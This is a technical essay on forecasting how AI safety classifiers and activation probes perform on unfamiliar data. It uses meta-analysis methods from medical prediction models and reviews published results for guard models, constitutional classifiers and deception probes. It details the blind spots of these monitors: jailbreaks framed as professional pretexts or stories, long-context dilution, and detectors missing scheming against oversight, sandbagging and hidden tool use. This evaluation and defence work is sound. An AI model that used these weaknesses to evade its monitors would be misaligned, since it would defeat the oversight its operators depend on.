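The developer converts a logit x back to an AUROC by calculating 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The mean logit converts to 0.90, while the ordinary average of the five AUROCs is 0.87, because the logit scale gives less influence to the one very low score. Without the logit transformation, the upper end of the prediction interval would be 1.17, which is impossible because an AUROC can't exceed 1. With the transformation, using k − 2 degrees of freedom would reduce the lower end from 0.33 to 0.24.

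The same steps work for recall or the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, with the rate in place of the AUROC. Using these rates also allows a forecast from sources that contain only harmful or only harmless prompts.

### What five sources can and cannot establish

The lower end of the prediction interval is below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A tool can do worse than guessing if it relies on a shortcut that usually gives the wrong answer on a new source, but the example gives little reason to expect that. The lower end is this low mainly because five results are too few to estimate the spread between sources precisely. If the logits are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.57 to 2.74.

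The probability that performance will fall below a useful threshold is often easier to act on than the ends of an interval. In the example, the next source has about a 25% chance of an AUROC below 0.80 and a 5% chance of one below 0.5. Five sources are therefore enough to show that the tool usually works and that its performance varies a lot, but not that it will reach 0.80 on the next source, even though it did on four of the five.

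More sources would improve the prediction, but only up to a point. The following table uses the same mean and standard deviation as the example but varies the number of sources.

| Sources | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 to 0.97 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.53 to 0.99 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 0.57 to 0.98 |

The confidence interval eventually shrinks to a point, but the prediction interval does not, because the sources really differ. To narrow the prediction interval further, the developer has to build a tool that performs more evenly across sources or define the target more narrowly.

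With only two or three sources, the estimate of τ² can be zero by chance, which makes the interval far too narrow. In *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, which draws on 1,603 external validations of 469 heart-disease models, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024) recommend adding prior information about τ in such cases. Even with more sources, a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of new sources only on average over many meta-analyses. Any single interval may cover much more or much less, so *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution.

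The forecast also depends on a judgement that statisticians call exchangeability. Before seeing the results, the developer must have no reason to expect the new source to be easier or harder than the others. Five public datasets of English prompts may support a forecast for a sixth such dataset, but not for prompts in Thai or for attackers who have studied the tool.

### Partial pooling

An operator may have a small test on the new source itself. Partial pooling combines that result with the average over the other sources:

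estimate for source i = λ_i × μ̂ + (1 − λ_i) × y_i

λ_i = s_i² / (s_i² + τ̂²)

The weight on the average, λ_i, is large when the local test is small and noisy, or when sources barely differ. It approaches zero as the local test grows.

Suppose the operator tests the tool from the example on 10 harmful and 200 harmless requests from its own traffic and gets an AUROC of 0.80. The standard error on the logit scale is about 0.53, so s² is 0.28 and λ is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.91), or 0.24. The estimate is 0.24 × 2.17 + 0.76 × 1.39 = 1.57, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.83.

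The 95% interval for the combined estimate runs from about 0.66 to 0.92. It is slightly too narrow because the calculation treats μ and τ as known. The local test alone gives 0.58 to 0.92, and the other five sources alone give 0.33 to 0.99. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from the ten harmful requests in the local test, and the other sources mainly raise the lower end.

Partial pooling can also hide a real problem. If the operator tested its own traffic because it suspected a new kind of attack, a low score there is probably not bad luck, and pulling the score toward the average would make the tool look safer than it is.

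### Medical losses as a reference class

Many published safety tools have no results from left-out sources. An evaluator can then look at how much performance other prediction models lost on new data. The largest such record is *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), which covers 1,382 models that predict heart disease, stroke and related outcomes. The search found 2,030 tests of these models on outside data, but more than half of the models had never been tested this way.

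The median AUROC was 0.77 in development and 0.73 on new patients. As a share of the original AUROC's distance from 0.5, the median change was −11.1%, and the middle half of the changes ran from −32.4% to +2.7%. Clinicians also judged how closely the new patients resembled the original ones by comparing recruitment settings, eligibility rules, treatments, time periods and length of follow-up. The last column below applies each group's changes to a safety tool with an AUROC of 0.97.

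| New patients | Tests classified | Median change | Middle half of changes | 0.97 would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | −3.7% | −13.2% to +3.1% | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) |
| Related | 862 | −9.0% | −27.6% to +3.9% | 0.93 (0.84 to 0.99) |
| Distantly related | 717 | −17.2% | −42.3% to 0% | 0.89 (0.77 to 0.97) |

A quarter of the results in each group were worse than the lower figure, so these ranges are much narrower than 95% prediction intervals. But they include considerable sampling error, because the median test contained only 68 patients with the predicted outcome. Similarity explains only part of the variation, and the three ranges overlap heavily.

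The losses start from the AUROC reported in development, which often includes some optimism, so they are somewhat too large for a cross-validated score.

The choice of scale is a larger difficulty. Losing 17.2% of its margin above chance takes a typical medical model from 0.77 to 0.72. The same percentage loss would take a safety tool from 0.97 to 0.89, but the same fall on the logit scale would take it only to 0.96. Under the normal model, recall at 1% false positives would be just over a quarter at 0.89 and 57% at 0.96. Medical data cannot show which scale is right, because few medical models start so high. The results for Fomin's main probe favour the larger discount. On left-out sources, the probe lost 17% of its margin above chance, much like the distantly related medical models, but its fall on the logit scale was about thirteen times theirs.

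### How much of the loss comes from more uniform patients

Published tests may be unrepresentative, so Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues ran their own in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (2022). They ran 158 tests of 104 published models on patients from clinical trials. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the median relative loss was 49%. The loss was 30% on related patients and 55% on distantly related ones.

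Some of this loss does not reflect any error in the models. Trials admit patients who resemble one another, and similar patients are harder to rank. To separate the two causes, Gulati and colleagues calculated a model-based AUROC, the score each model would get on the new patients if all its predicted risks were correct. The calculation uses only the predictions. It takes every pair of patients with different predicted risks, and weights each possible outcome by its probability under the model:

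model-based AUROC = Σ p_i(1 − p_j) over pairs with p_i > p_j / Σ p_i(1 − p_j) over all pairs with i ≠ j

where p_i is the predicted risk for patient i, and tied pairs count as half in the numerator. If all patients have the same predicted risk, the result is 0.5, however accurate that prediction is.

The median model-based AUROC was 0.68, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.68 reflects patients being more alike, and the drop from 0.68 to 0.64 reflects errors in the models. By these medians, patients account for two thirds of the total drop, although Gulati and colleagues put the share at about half. Van Calster and colleagues put it at a third, apparently because they attributed the second drop to the patients instead of the first. Half is the safest figure because it comes from the team that had the data.

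An operator can calculate a model-based AUROC from unlabelled traffic if the tool returns probabilities. If it is well below the published AUROC, the new traffic is probably harder to classify. But overconfident probabilities make the model-based AUROC too high, so a high value is weak evidence of good performance unless the operator has also checked the tool's calibration.

### Four covid-19 models in many hospitals

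A forecast needs the spread of one model's performance across places, but the reviews of heart-disease models mostly compare different models. de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, measured this spread using data on about 47,000 hospital patients in 18 countries. They treated each hospital, study or country as a cluster and pooled the AUROCs on the logit scale. The final column gives the approximate τ, calculated from their published intervals.

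| Model | AUROC in development | Clusters | Pooled AUROC | Confidence interval | Prediction interval | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 0.79 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.1 |
| Wang clinical model | 0.88 | 24 | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 0.3 |
| Xie | 0.89 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.3 |
| Hu | 0.90 | 16 | 0.74 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.41 to 0.92 | 0.6 |

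The Wang model's average score is known to within about 0.04, but its performance at a new hospital could be anywhere from weak to good. The model with the lowest score in development did best elsewhere and varied least. Its developers used patients from 260 hospitals, while Hu's team used patients from only one. This may be why it did better, but a comparison of four models tested on different sets of hospitals cannot prove it.

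The predicted number of deaths was even less reliable than the ranking of patients. On average, 35% fewer patients died than the Wang model predicted. For a new cluster, the prediction interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A safety tool's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold is similarly unreliable on a new source.

An evaluator with only one left-out result can borrow a value of τ to get a rough interval. Ignoring sampling error, the difference between two sources has a standard deviation of √2 × τ. If a guard has an AUROC of 0.93 on one left-out source, a τ of 0.3 gives a prediction interval of 0.85 to 0.97 for the next source. The τ of 0.95 from the worked example widens the interval to 0.49 to 0.99. The medical values of τ are probably too small for activation probes, because Fomin's AUROCs on six mixed sources, which range from 0.655 to 0.994,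 suggest a τ of roughly 1.8.

### Why no model is finally validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is truly validated. Their first reason is that populations differ, even between hospitals of the same type in one country. In a study of ovarian tumours, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Every model tested had a higher AUROC at the specialist centres.

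They also point out that people measure the same thing differently. The Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung, includes a judgment about whether another diagnosis is less likely, and doctors often disagree about it. Finally, populations and measurements change over time. Using a model can also change the outcomes. If doctors treat the patients it flags, some of the predicted deaths don't happen. A guard classifier has a similar effect when blocked users reword their requests or go elsewhere.

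Van Calster and colleagues therefore object to journals that require new models to come with "an external validation". One favourable test gives little evidence about performance in other places, and the requirement encourages researchers to report whichever test went well. Performance can vary widely between places. Wessler and colleagues found 94 tests of one version of EuroSCORE, which predicts death from heart surgery, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.90.

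Van Calster and colleagues object to treating validation as a yes-or-no status. They accept that good results from dozens of varied, recent settings would be reassuring, even though no set of tests can cover the future and guarantee performance. The missing guarantee matters less in practice as the prediction interval narrows and the tested sources more closely resemble the target. An operator can rely on QRISK2's ranking of patients in a new British practice far more than on the Hu model's ranking in a new country, although neither model is finally validated.

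### How far the medical analogy holds

Safety classifiers and medical models lose performance for some of the same reasons. Both can learn shortcuts tied to a source, both depend on labels that people apply inconsistently, and both are developed on selected cases but used on ordinary ones. Riley, Ensor and colleagues cite a rule that researchers developed among hospital outpatients to rule out blood clots in the leg. Of the patients it rated low-risk, 3% had a clot in that group, compared with 12% among family doctors' patients. A safety classifier built on blatant requests for harmful content could fail in the same way when real users make subtler ones.

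The random-effects model treats the next source as a random draw. This assumption fits worst when attackers adapt, because they can try several formats and keep the one that works. In the worked example, the average AUROC was 0.90, but the tool's lowest AUROC across ten formats drawn at random from the same distribution would typically be about 0.67. An attacker who designs a format to defeat the tool could lower the AUROC further.

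Safety classifiers also have far more parameters than medical models. The typical heart-disease model in the review by Wessler and colleagues had about 22 patients with the outcome for each variable. A probe with 4,096 weights and 500 harmful training examples has about one harmful example for every eight weights. Cross-validation can correct for the resulting overestimate of performance, but not for the greater freedom to learn shortcuts. However, a guard built on a large language model might handle unfamiliar wording better than a model trained from scratch, so the number of parameters alone is not enough to tell whether the medical figures are too high or too low for safety classifiers.

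Selective publication probably makes the reported losses too small in both fields. Wessler and colleagues found that models lost 9.8 percentage points less when the test appeared in the same article as the model than when unconnected researchers ran it. Adjusting for other differences reduced the gap to 5.5 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 11.9, so the evidence is only suggestive. Gulati and colleagues measured a 49% loss, far larger than the 11.1% in published tests. More uniform patients account for about half of that loss, but the rest is still roughly twice the published figure. Older trial data and less similar patients may explain some of that difference.

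For a guard or probe that will face an unfamiliar source, the distantly related group is the most sensible medical comparison. If a missed attack would do serious harm, the group's lower quartile, a loss of 42%, is a better planning figure than its median. This judgement rests on analogy and covers only users who are not trying to defeat the tool. To avoid choosing the group that gives the most convenient answer, the evaluator should have someone else judge the similarity without seeing the tool's score, as Gulati and colleagues did.

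## Losses reported for safety classifiers that read text

Medical loss rates are a substitute for measurements on guard classifiers themselves. Researchers have published several such measurements since 2025, but some compare test sets that differ in more than how new their data is to the classifier. For example, one set may contain a higher proportion of harmful prompts, or its labels may follow a different policy. An evaluator who discounts a score by the whole reported gap may therefore be correcting for a loss that did not occur.

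### Ten guards on public and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts give a harmful request a professional or academic pretext, such as a security test or a thesis. Every guard was less accurate on the new prompts, with harmful and harmless prompts counted together. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell by 57.2 points, from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points.

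Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that let every prompt through would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one. It would appear to lose 32 points, although it detected no harm in either set.

These counts require some reconstruction because the rows of the dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The difference is 100 harmless prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench, which appear in the table but not in the error analysis counts. The published accuracies are consistent with the counts only if these prompts are left out.

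Recall, the share of harmful prompts a guard catches, does not depend on the proportion of harmful to harmless prompts, and the published figures put it within a narrow range. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 49 of the new prompts correctly. Up to ten of those could be harmless prompts, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. The same calculation works for the nine guards with published results on both sets.

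| Guard | Reported fall in accuracy | Recall on public prompts | Recall on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
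| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard-8B lost more than 50 points of recall. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point fall in accuracy comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B shows no clear loss either. The new set has only 135 harmful prompts, so the sampling error is about 8 points either way, which is too large to distinguish a loss of 5 points from none.

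Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better for operators who expect new attacks. But both wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard-8B, and a guard that flags more of everything will also catch more new attacks.

### How much of the gap is contamination

Young offers contamination as a possible explanation for the large gaps but accepts that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts are both unpublished and subtler than the public ones, so the effects of these two differences cannot be separated. Comparing recall on old and new blunt prompts of equal difficulty would isolate the advantage from contamination and test-set reuse, and comparing new blunt prompts with new subtle ones would isolate the effect of framing. The new set includes ten direct requests for dangerous help, but recall measured on ten prompts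 can be off by 30 points.

Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B was 6 points less accurate than Qwen3Guard-8B on the public prompts but 13 points more accurate on the new ones, although the two make similar numbers of errors on harmless prompts. This reversal is weak evidence that the new prompts were not simply harder for every guard, because then the ranking should have stayed the same, as it did on ImageNet. Contamination or training for the test task could explain the reversal, but so could a particular weakness of Qwen3Guard-8B to professional pretexts.

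Some of the "harmful" new prompts are also arguably harmless. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another pleads for a late refund after a grandmother's death. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but a guard's policy may differ from theirs. The most debatable prompts are the 48 boundary cases, emotional appeals and business pretexts. Even if Qwen3Guard-8B missed all 48 and none of them should count, its recall on the rest would be at most 56%, a loss of at least 33 points.

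Errors may also arise when software converts a guard's output into a verdict. Qwen's guards can label a text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested a smaller Qwen guard on 79,331 texts. Its recall was 84% when they counted "controversial" as unsafe and 47% when they counted it as safe. Young mentions only "safe" and "unsafe" when describing how this kind of output was parsed. If the subtle prompts were often labelled "controversial" and the software counted that label as safe, part of the 57-point gap is an artefact of the parsing.

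Recall for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also depends on how outputs without a usable verdict are counted. The model caught half of the harmful prompts but explicitly allowed only 12.5% of them, so most of its misses must be outputs of this kind. In 11.1% of all its responses, it carried out the request instead of judging it. Blocking every prompt that gets no verdict would raise recall to as much as 87% but also increase false positives.

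Qwen3Guard-8B therefore probably lost a great deal of recall, but the 57 points are a poor discount to apply to any other guard.

### Harm of a kind missing from the training data

Evaluators usually cannot know what data a commercial guard was trained on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guards. Their benchmark, MOOD, provides 85,164 labelled conversations for training and seven test sets of failures that the training data excludes. They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations and measured recall, so neither contamination nor the class mix can distort the comparison.

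The results below are for a guard built on the language model Gemma 2 9B. The last column uses the same normal model as before to convert recall into a loss of AUROC's margin above chance.

| Test set | Recall at 1% false positives | Approximate loss of margin |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | – |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 1% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 11% |
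| Scheming against oversight | 37.1% | 15% |
| Hidden use of software tools | 2.8% | 77% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | over 100% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | over 100% |

Average recall on the seven unfamiliar failures is 31.3%. Feng and colleagues report 38.8%, and the *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* repeats that figure, but it matches the table only if the average includes the familiar test set.

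Flagging conversations at random would catch 1% of the ones in each set, so the guard did worse than chance on two of the sets. A shortcut probably explains the result for false claims about tools. When training conversations included tool calls, the calls always succeeded and those conversations were safe, so the guard seems to have treated any tool call as a sign of safety.

The medical planning figure of a 42% loss would have exceeded the actual loss in four of these failures and fallen far short of it in the other three. No percentage discount is reliable for a kind of harm that the training data may not contain, so the operator should assume that recall on it could be close to zero until someone tests it.

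Commercial guards are trained on a wider range of failures than this one was. To see whether variety helps, Feng and colleagues added six of the failures to the training data and tested the guard on the seventh. They compared it with six guards that were each given only one of the added failures in training, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. The guard with varied training did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but the difference was small for most of the other failures.

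False positives can change just as abruptly. The guard flagged none of 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Combining it with a detector for text unlike the training data raised average recall on the seven failures from 31% to 38%, but the combination flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, even though its false-positive rate on familiar conversations was still 1%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut the rate on Swahili to 7.6%.

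### New policies and new formats

Some guards read the operator's rules together with the text, and their verdicts should change when the rules do. *LPG* (2026) reports a test of DynaGuard-8B, a guard built for this purpose. The researchers took texts that broke certain rules, deleted those rules and kept the other rules, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general language model half its size, switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first.

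DynaGuard-8B seems to have partly memorised what a violation usually looks like. Shuffling the rules, which should make no difference, lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%. DynaGuard-8B still uses the rules, since it labelled most texts safe when all of them were deleted. The 36% may also be slightly unfair to it if some of the remaining rules still covered the same text. Even so, such a guard will probably block too much for an operator who permits something that most policies forbid, and a test that uses the training policies will not reveal this problem.

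A change of format can do similar damage. The same harmful request may reach a guard as a single prompt, as part of a long conversation or inside the record of an AI agent's actions. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, started from a small Qwen guard and retrained it on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

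Retraining raised F1 by 56.6 points on an unfamiliar format of agent records, and by 60.5 and 18.3 points on two benchmarks with unfamiliar policies. On ordinary prompts and replies, F1 changed by an average of only 0.35 points. The original guard's weakness on the unfamiliar format and policies was therefore not visible in its scores on ordinary benchmarks.

These gains are only a rough measure of the original loss. A guard that labels nearly everything safe has an F1 close to zero, and lowering its threshold might be enough to recover much of the lost F1. The guards' stated confidence was also unreliable. For every public guard that Pham and colleagues tested, confidence differed from accuracy by more than 30 points on average on at least one unfamiliar benchmark. An operator who sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would miss many errors.

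### Smaller losses between datasets

Safety classifiers lose less performance on new data when its format and definition of harm are similar to those of the training data. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same classifier separately on three public datasets and tested each version on all three. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Training data | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
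|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.6 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| ToxicChat | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |

The fairest comparison is within a column, because the test prompts and their labels stay the same. Training on a different dataset lowered scores by 6 to 20 points, and by 12 on average. For Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, the drop was 6 points in one direction and 9 in the other.

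Comparing scores along a row exaggerates the loss from training on a different dataset. The version trained on WildGuardMix scored 26 points lower on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' conversations with a chatbot, than on WildGuardMix. But even the version trained on ToxicChat scored 9 points lower on ToxicChat than the WildGuardMix version did on WildGuardMix. Only the other 17 points come from training on a different dataset, and part of that loss reflects differences in how the two datasets define harm.

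Changing the labels alone can produce differences of this size. Most of the texts that Harsh and colleagues used carry a toxicity score from 0 to 1, so the researchers had to choose the score above which a text counts as harmful. Raising that cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the Qwen guard's precision from 97% to 34% and raised its recall from 71% to 92%, even though its verdicts stayed the same. Much of the fall in precision reflects the drop in the share of texts labeled harmful, from 91% to 25%.

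Four other guards in the same study caught at least 99% of the harmful requests in each of two public collections, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The Qwen guard caught all of the requests in HarmBench but only 55% of those in StrongREJECT. The four guards' consistent results are limited evidence that they would do as well on new requests, because their developers could have trained them on both collections.

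The subject matter of the prompts may predict a loss better than the dataset they come from. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guards on policies from eight domains, such as social media. Recall for the commercial service Bedrock Guardrail ranged from 27% to 80% across the benchmark. But guards that did well in one part of a domain tended to do well in its other parts. An operator can therefore extrapolate from one social media platform to another more safely than from social media to another domain.

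### Refusals on live traffic

Few developers publish results from real use. Anthropic has done so for its constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a first prototype would have refused about 44% of traffic on the company's chatbot site. They had set the prototype to favour catching attacks, so this was not an unexpected loss on new data. An improved version refused about 1.74%.

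For a third version, limited to chemical weapons, they chose thresholds by testing on public data. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate for conversations of several turns. For single questions, the limit was a false-positive rate of 5%. On a random sample of 5,000 live conversations, the classifiers added 0.38 points to the refusal rate. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55 points. The measured increase was within the limits, but the limits were maximums rather than test results, so this comparison doesn't show how much performance changed in live use.

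Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set two classifier designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On live traffic, the designs refused 0.073% and 0.038%, so refusal rates were 1.4 and 2.6 times higher on the test set. Their final system refused 0.05% of live traffic over a month. Alfano and colleagues' probe for cyberattack help also raised fewer alarms on ordinary coding work than on its main test set. Developers often deliberately choose test conversations that are more difficult than most real requests.

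A refusal rate includes harmful requests that the classifier was right to block, so it isn't quite a false-positive rate. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful and the final system caught every one, a fifth of its 0.05% refusal rate would be correct refusals, and its false-positive rate would be 0.04%.

The rate for some users can also be much higher than the average over all traffic. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other classifiers did, even though all had the same refusal rate on WildChat. A company that serves chemists should therefore measure the rate on chemists' requests before relying on the 0.05% figure.

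Neither paper gives recall on live traffic, because nobody has labelled the harmful requests that got through. The first paper's closest substitute is a set of artificial jailbreak attempts, some of which used strategies missing from the training data. The chemical-weapons system blocked 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Attackers who adapt can cause larger losses than any static test shows.

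## Losses reported for activation probes

Reported losses for activation probes range from none to a complete reversal, in which the probe scores harmless cases above harmful ones. A probe has very many inputs but few training examples, so the examples do little to determine what it learns.

### Many probes fit the same training data

A linear probe gives each text the score w · x + b, where x is the vector of the text's activations, w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. Suppose x has 4,096 dimensions and the developer has 1,000 training examples. Then at least 3,096 independent directions are at right angles to every training example. If v is any combination of these directions, v · x is zero for all 1,000 examples, so the weights w and w + v give identical training scores. On new data, v · x may not be zero, so the two probes can disagree.

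A penalty on large weights removes this freedom by pushing v to zero, but the probe can still fit its training data with any feature that separates the two classes, even one unrelated to harm or deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason lie-detecting probes fail on new kinds of lies.

The problem is somewhat smaller than the number of dimensions suggests. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the variance of 8,192-dimensional activations was concentrated in fewer than 100 dimensions. But 100 dimensions can still hold several features that separate the training classes equally well, and the developer wants only one of them.

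Yoo and Skapars (2026) showed in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* that a probe can miss the right feature even when it is available. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect deception in role-play, then tested it on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). For comparison, they trained other probes on each test dataset with cross-validation, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most.

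| Test data | AUROC, trained on role-play | AUROC, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "confirm" version | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, "report" version | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The role-play activations therefore contained directions that separate honest from deceptive replies in all three datasets, but training on role-play put the weight on other directions. Yoo and Skapars used labelled test examples to choose about 15 of the 100 directions, but still learned the weights from role-play. This raised the two lowest scores to 0.929 and 0.832. When a language model instead chose the directions that seemed general, without using any test data, these scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

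### Probes that recognise the form of a request

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections. When tested on two other collections of harmful prompts, they caught 0% to 31% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench, depending on the language model and the training data. They also flagged as harmful 5% to 21% of the harmless instructions from a collection not used in training.

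Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had GPT-4o reword the harmless versions to change their form as well. The table gives the share of rewritten AdvBench prompts that the probes still flagged as harmful.

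| Language model | Harmless, same form | Harmless, different form |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 76% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74% | 0.2% |

The probes had mostly learned to recognise short, blunt instructions. They also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Wang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs was usually more than 95% accurate on the original collections. The collections are therefore easy to tell apart by their wording, but the probes may not have used the same words. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence of what the probes used, but it doesn't prove that activations lack information about harm. The training data contained few harmless prompts in the form of the harmful ones, so the probes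 could do well in training without learning the difference.

Adding more sources to the training data may not be enough to prevent these losses. Fomin trained a probe for the same Llama model on many more sources, and it caught 45% of AdvBench and HarmBench combined when both were left out of training. The better of Wang and colleagues' two Llama probes caught 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench.

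### From short inputs to long ones

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to its model Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of these probes on short prompts and tested them on long inputs, which they made by placing a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of computer code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads).

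| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

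The plain average fails because harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones. If 100 tokens out of a million belong to the harmful request, they make up 0.01% of the average. Taking the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but the more harmless tokens an input contains, the more likely it is that one of them looks harmful to the probe. One version of this design flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs.

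The window is a compromise. For the ten tokens ending at position t, the probe calculates

window score at t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

where v_j is the score of token j and α_j is its learned attention weight. The highest window score becomes the score of the whole input. A short harmful passage can fill a window, while a single odd token usually can't dominate one. An automated search also found a design that handled long inputs well, missing 4.8% of the long attacks and flagging 1.7% of the long harmless inputs.

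Training directly on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues chose the window design after comparing test results, so its figures are probably slightly too good. Choosing it that way could not explain a fall in missed attacks from 99% to 3%, however.

The new design solved only the problem of length. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories. Google has since deployed probes against cyberattack misuse in Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that deployment. They recommend sending uncertain cases to a language model. In their tests, this produced fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

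### Deception probes on a different kind of lie

A deception probe is meant to detect when a model says something it believes to be false. In 2025, Apollo Research reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for such probes on Llama-3.3-70B. A 2026 replication applied the method to five smaller models, using Apollo's datasets on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. When the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, the mean AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across 30 tests on a different dataset from the one used for training, the mean was 0.468. The probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

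These results don't refute the original ones, because the small models were run on replies generated by the 70B model, and the role-play data is free dialogue while the sandbagging data is multiple-choice. The result also depends on details of the method. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging had an AUROC of 0.157 in the replication, which used a layer about a quarter of the way through the model. Yoo and Skapars used a layer near the middle and found 0.606. Cross-validation within the role-play data would not have revealed this difference, even if it repeated the choice of layer inside each fold.

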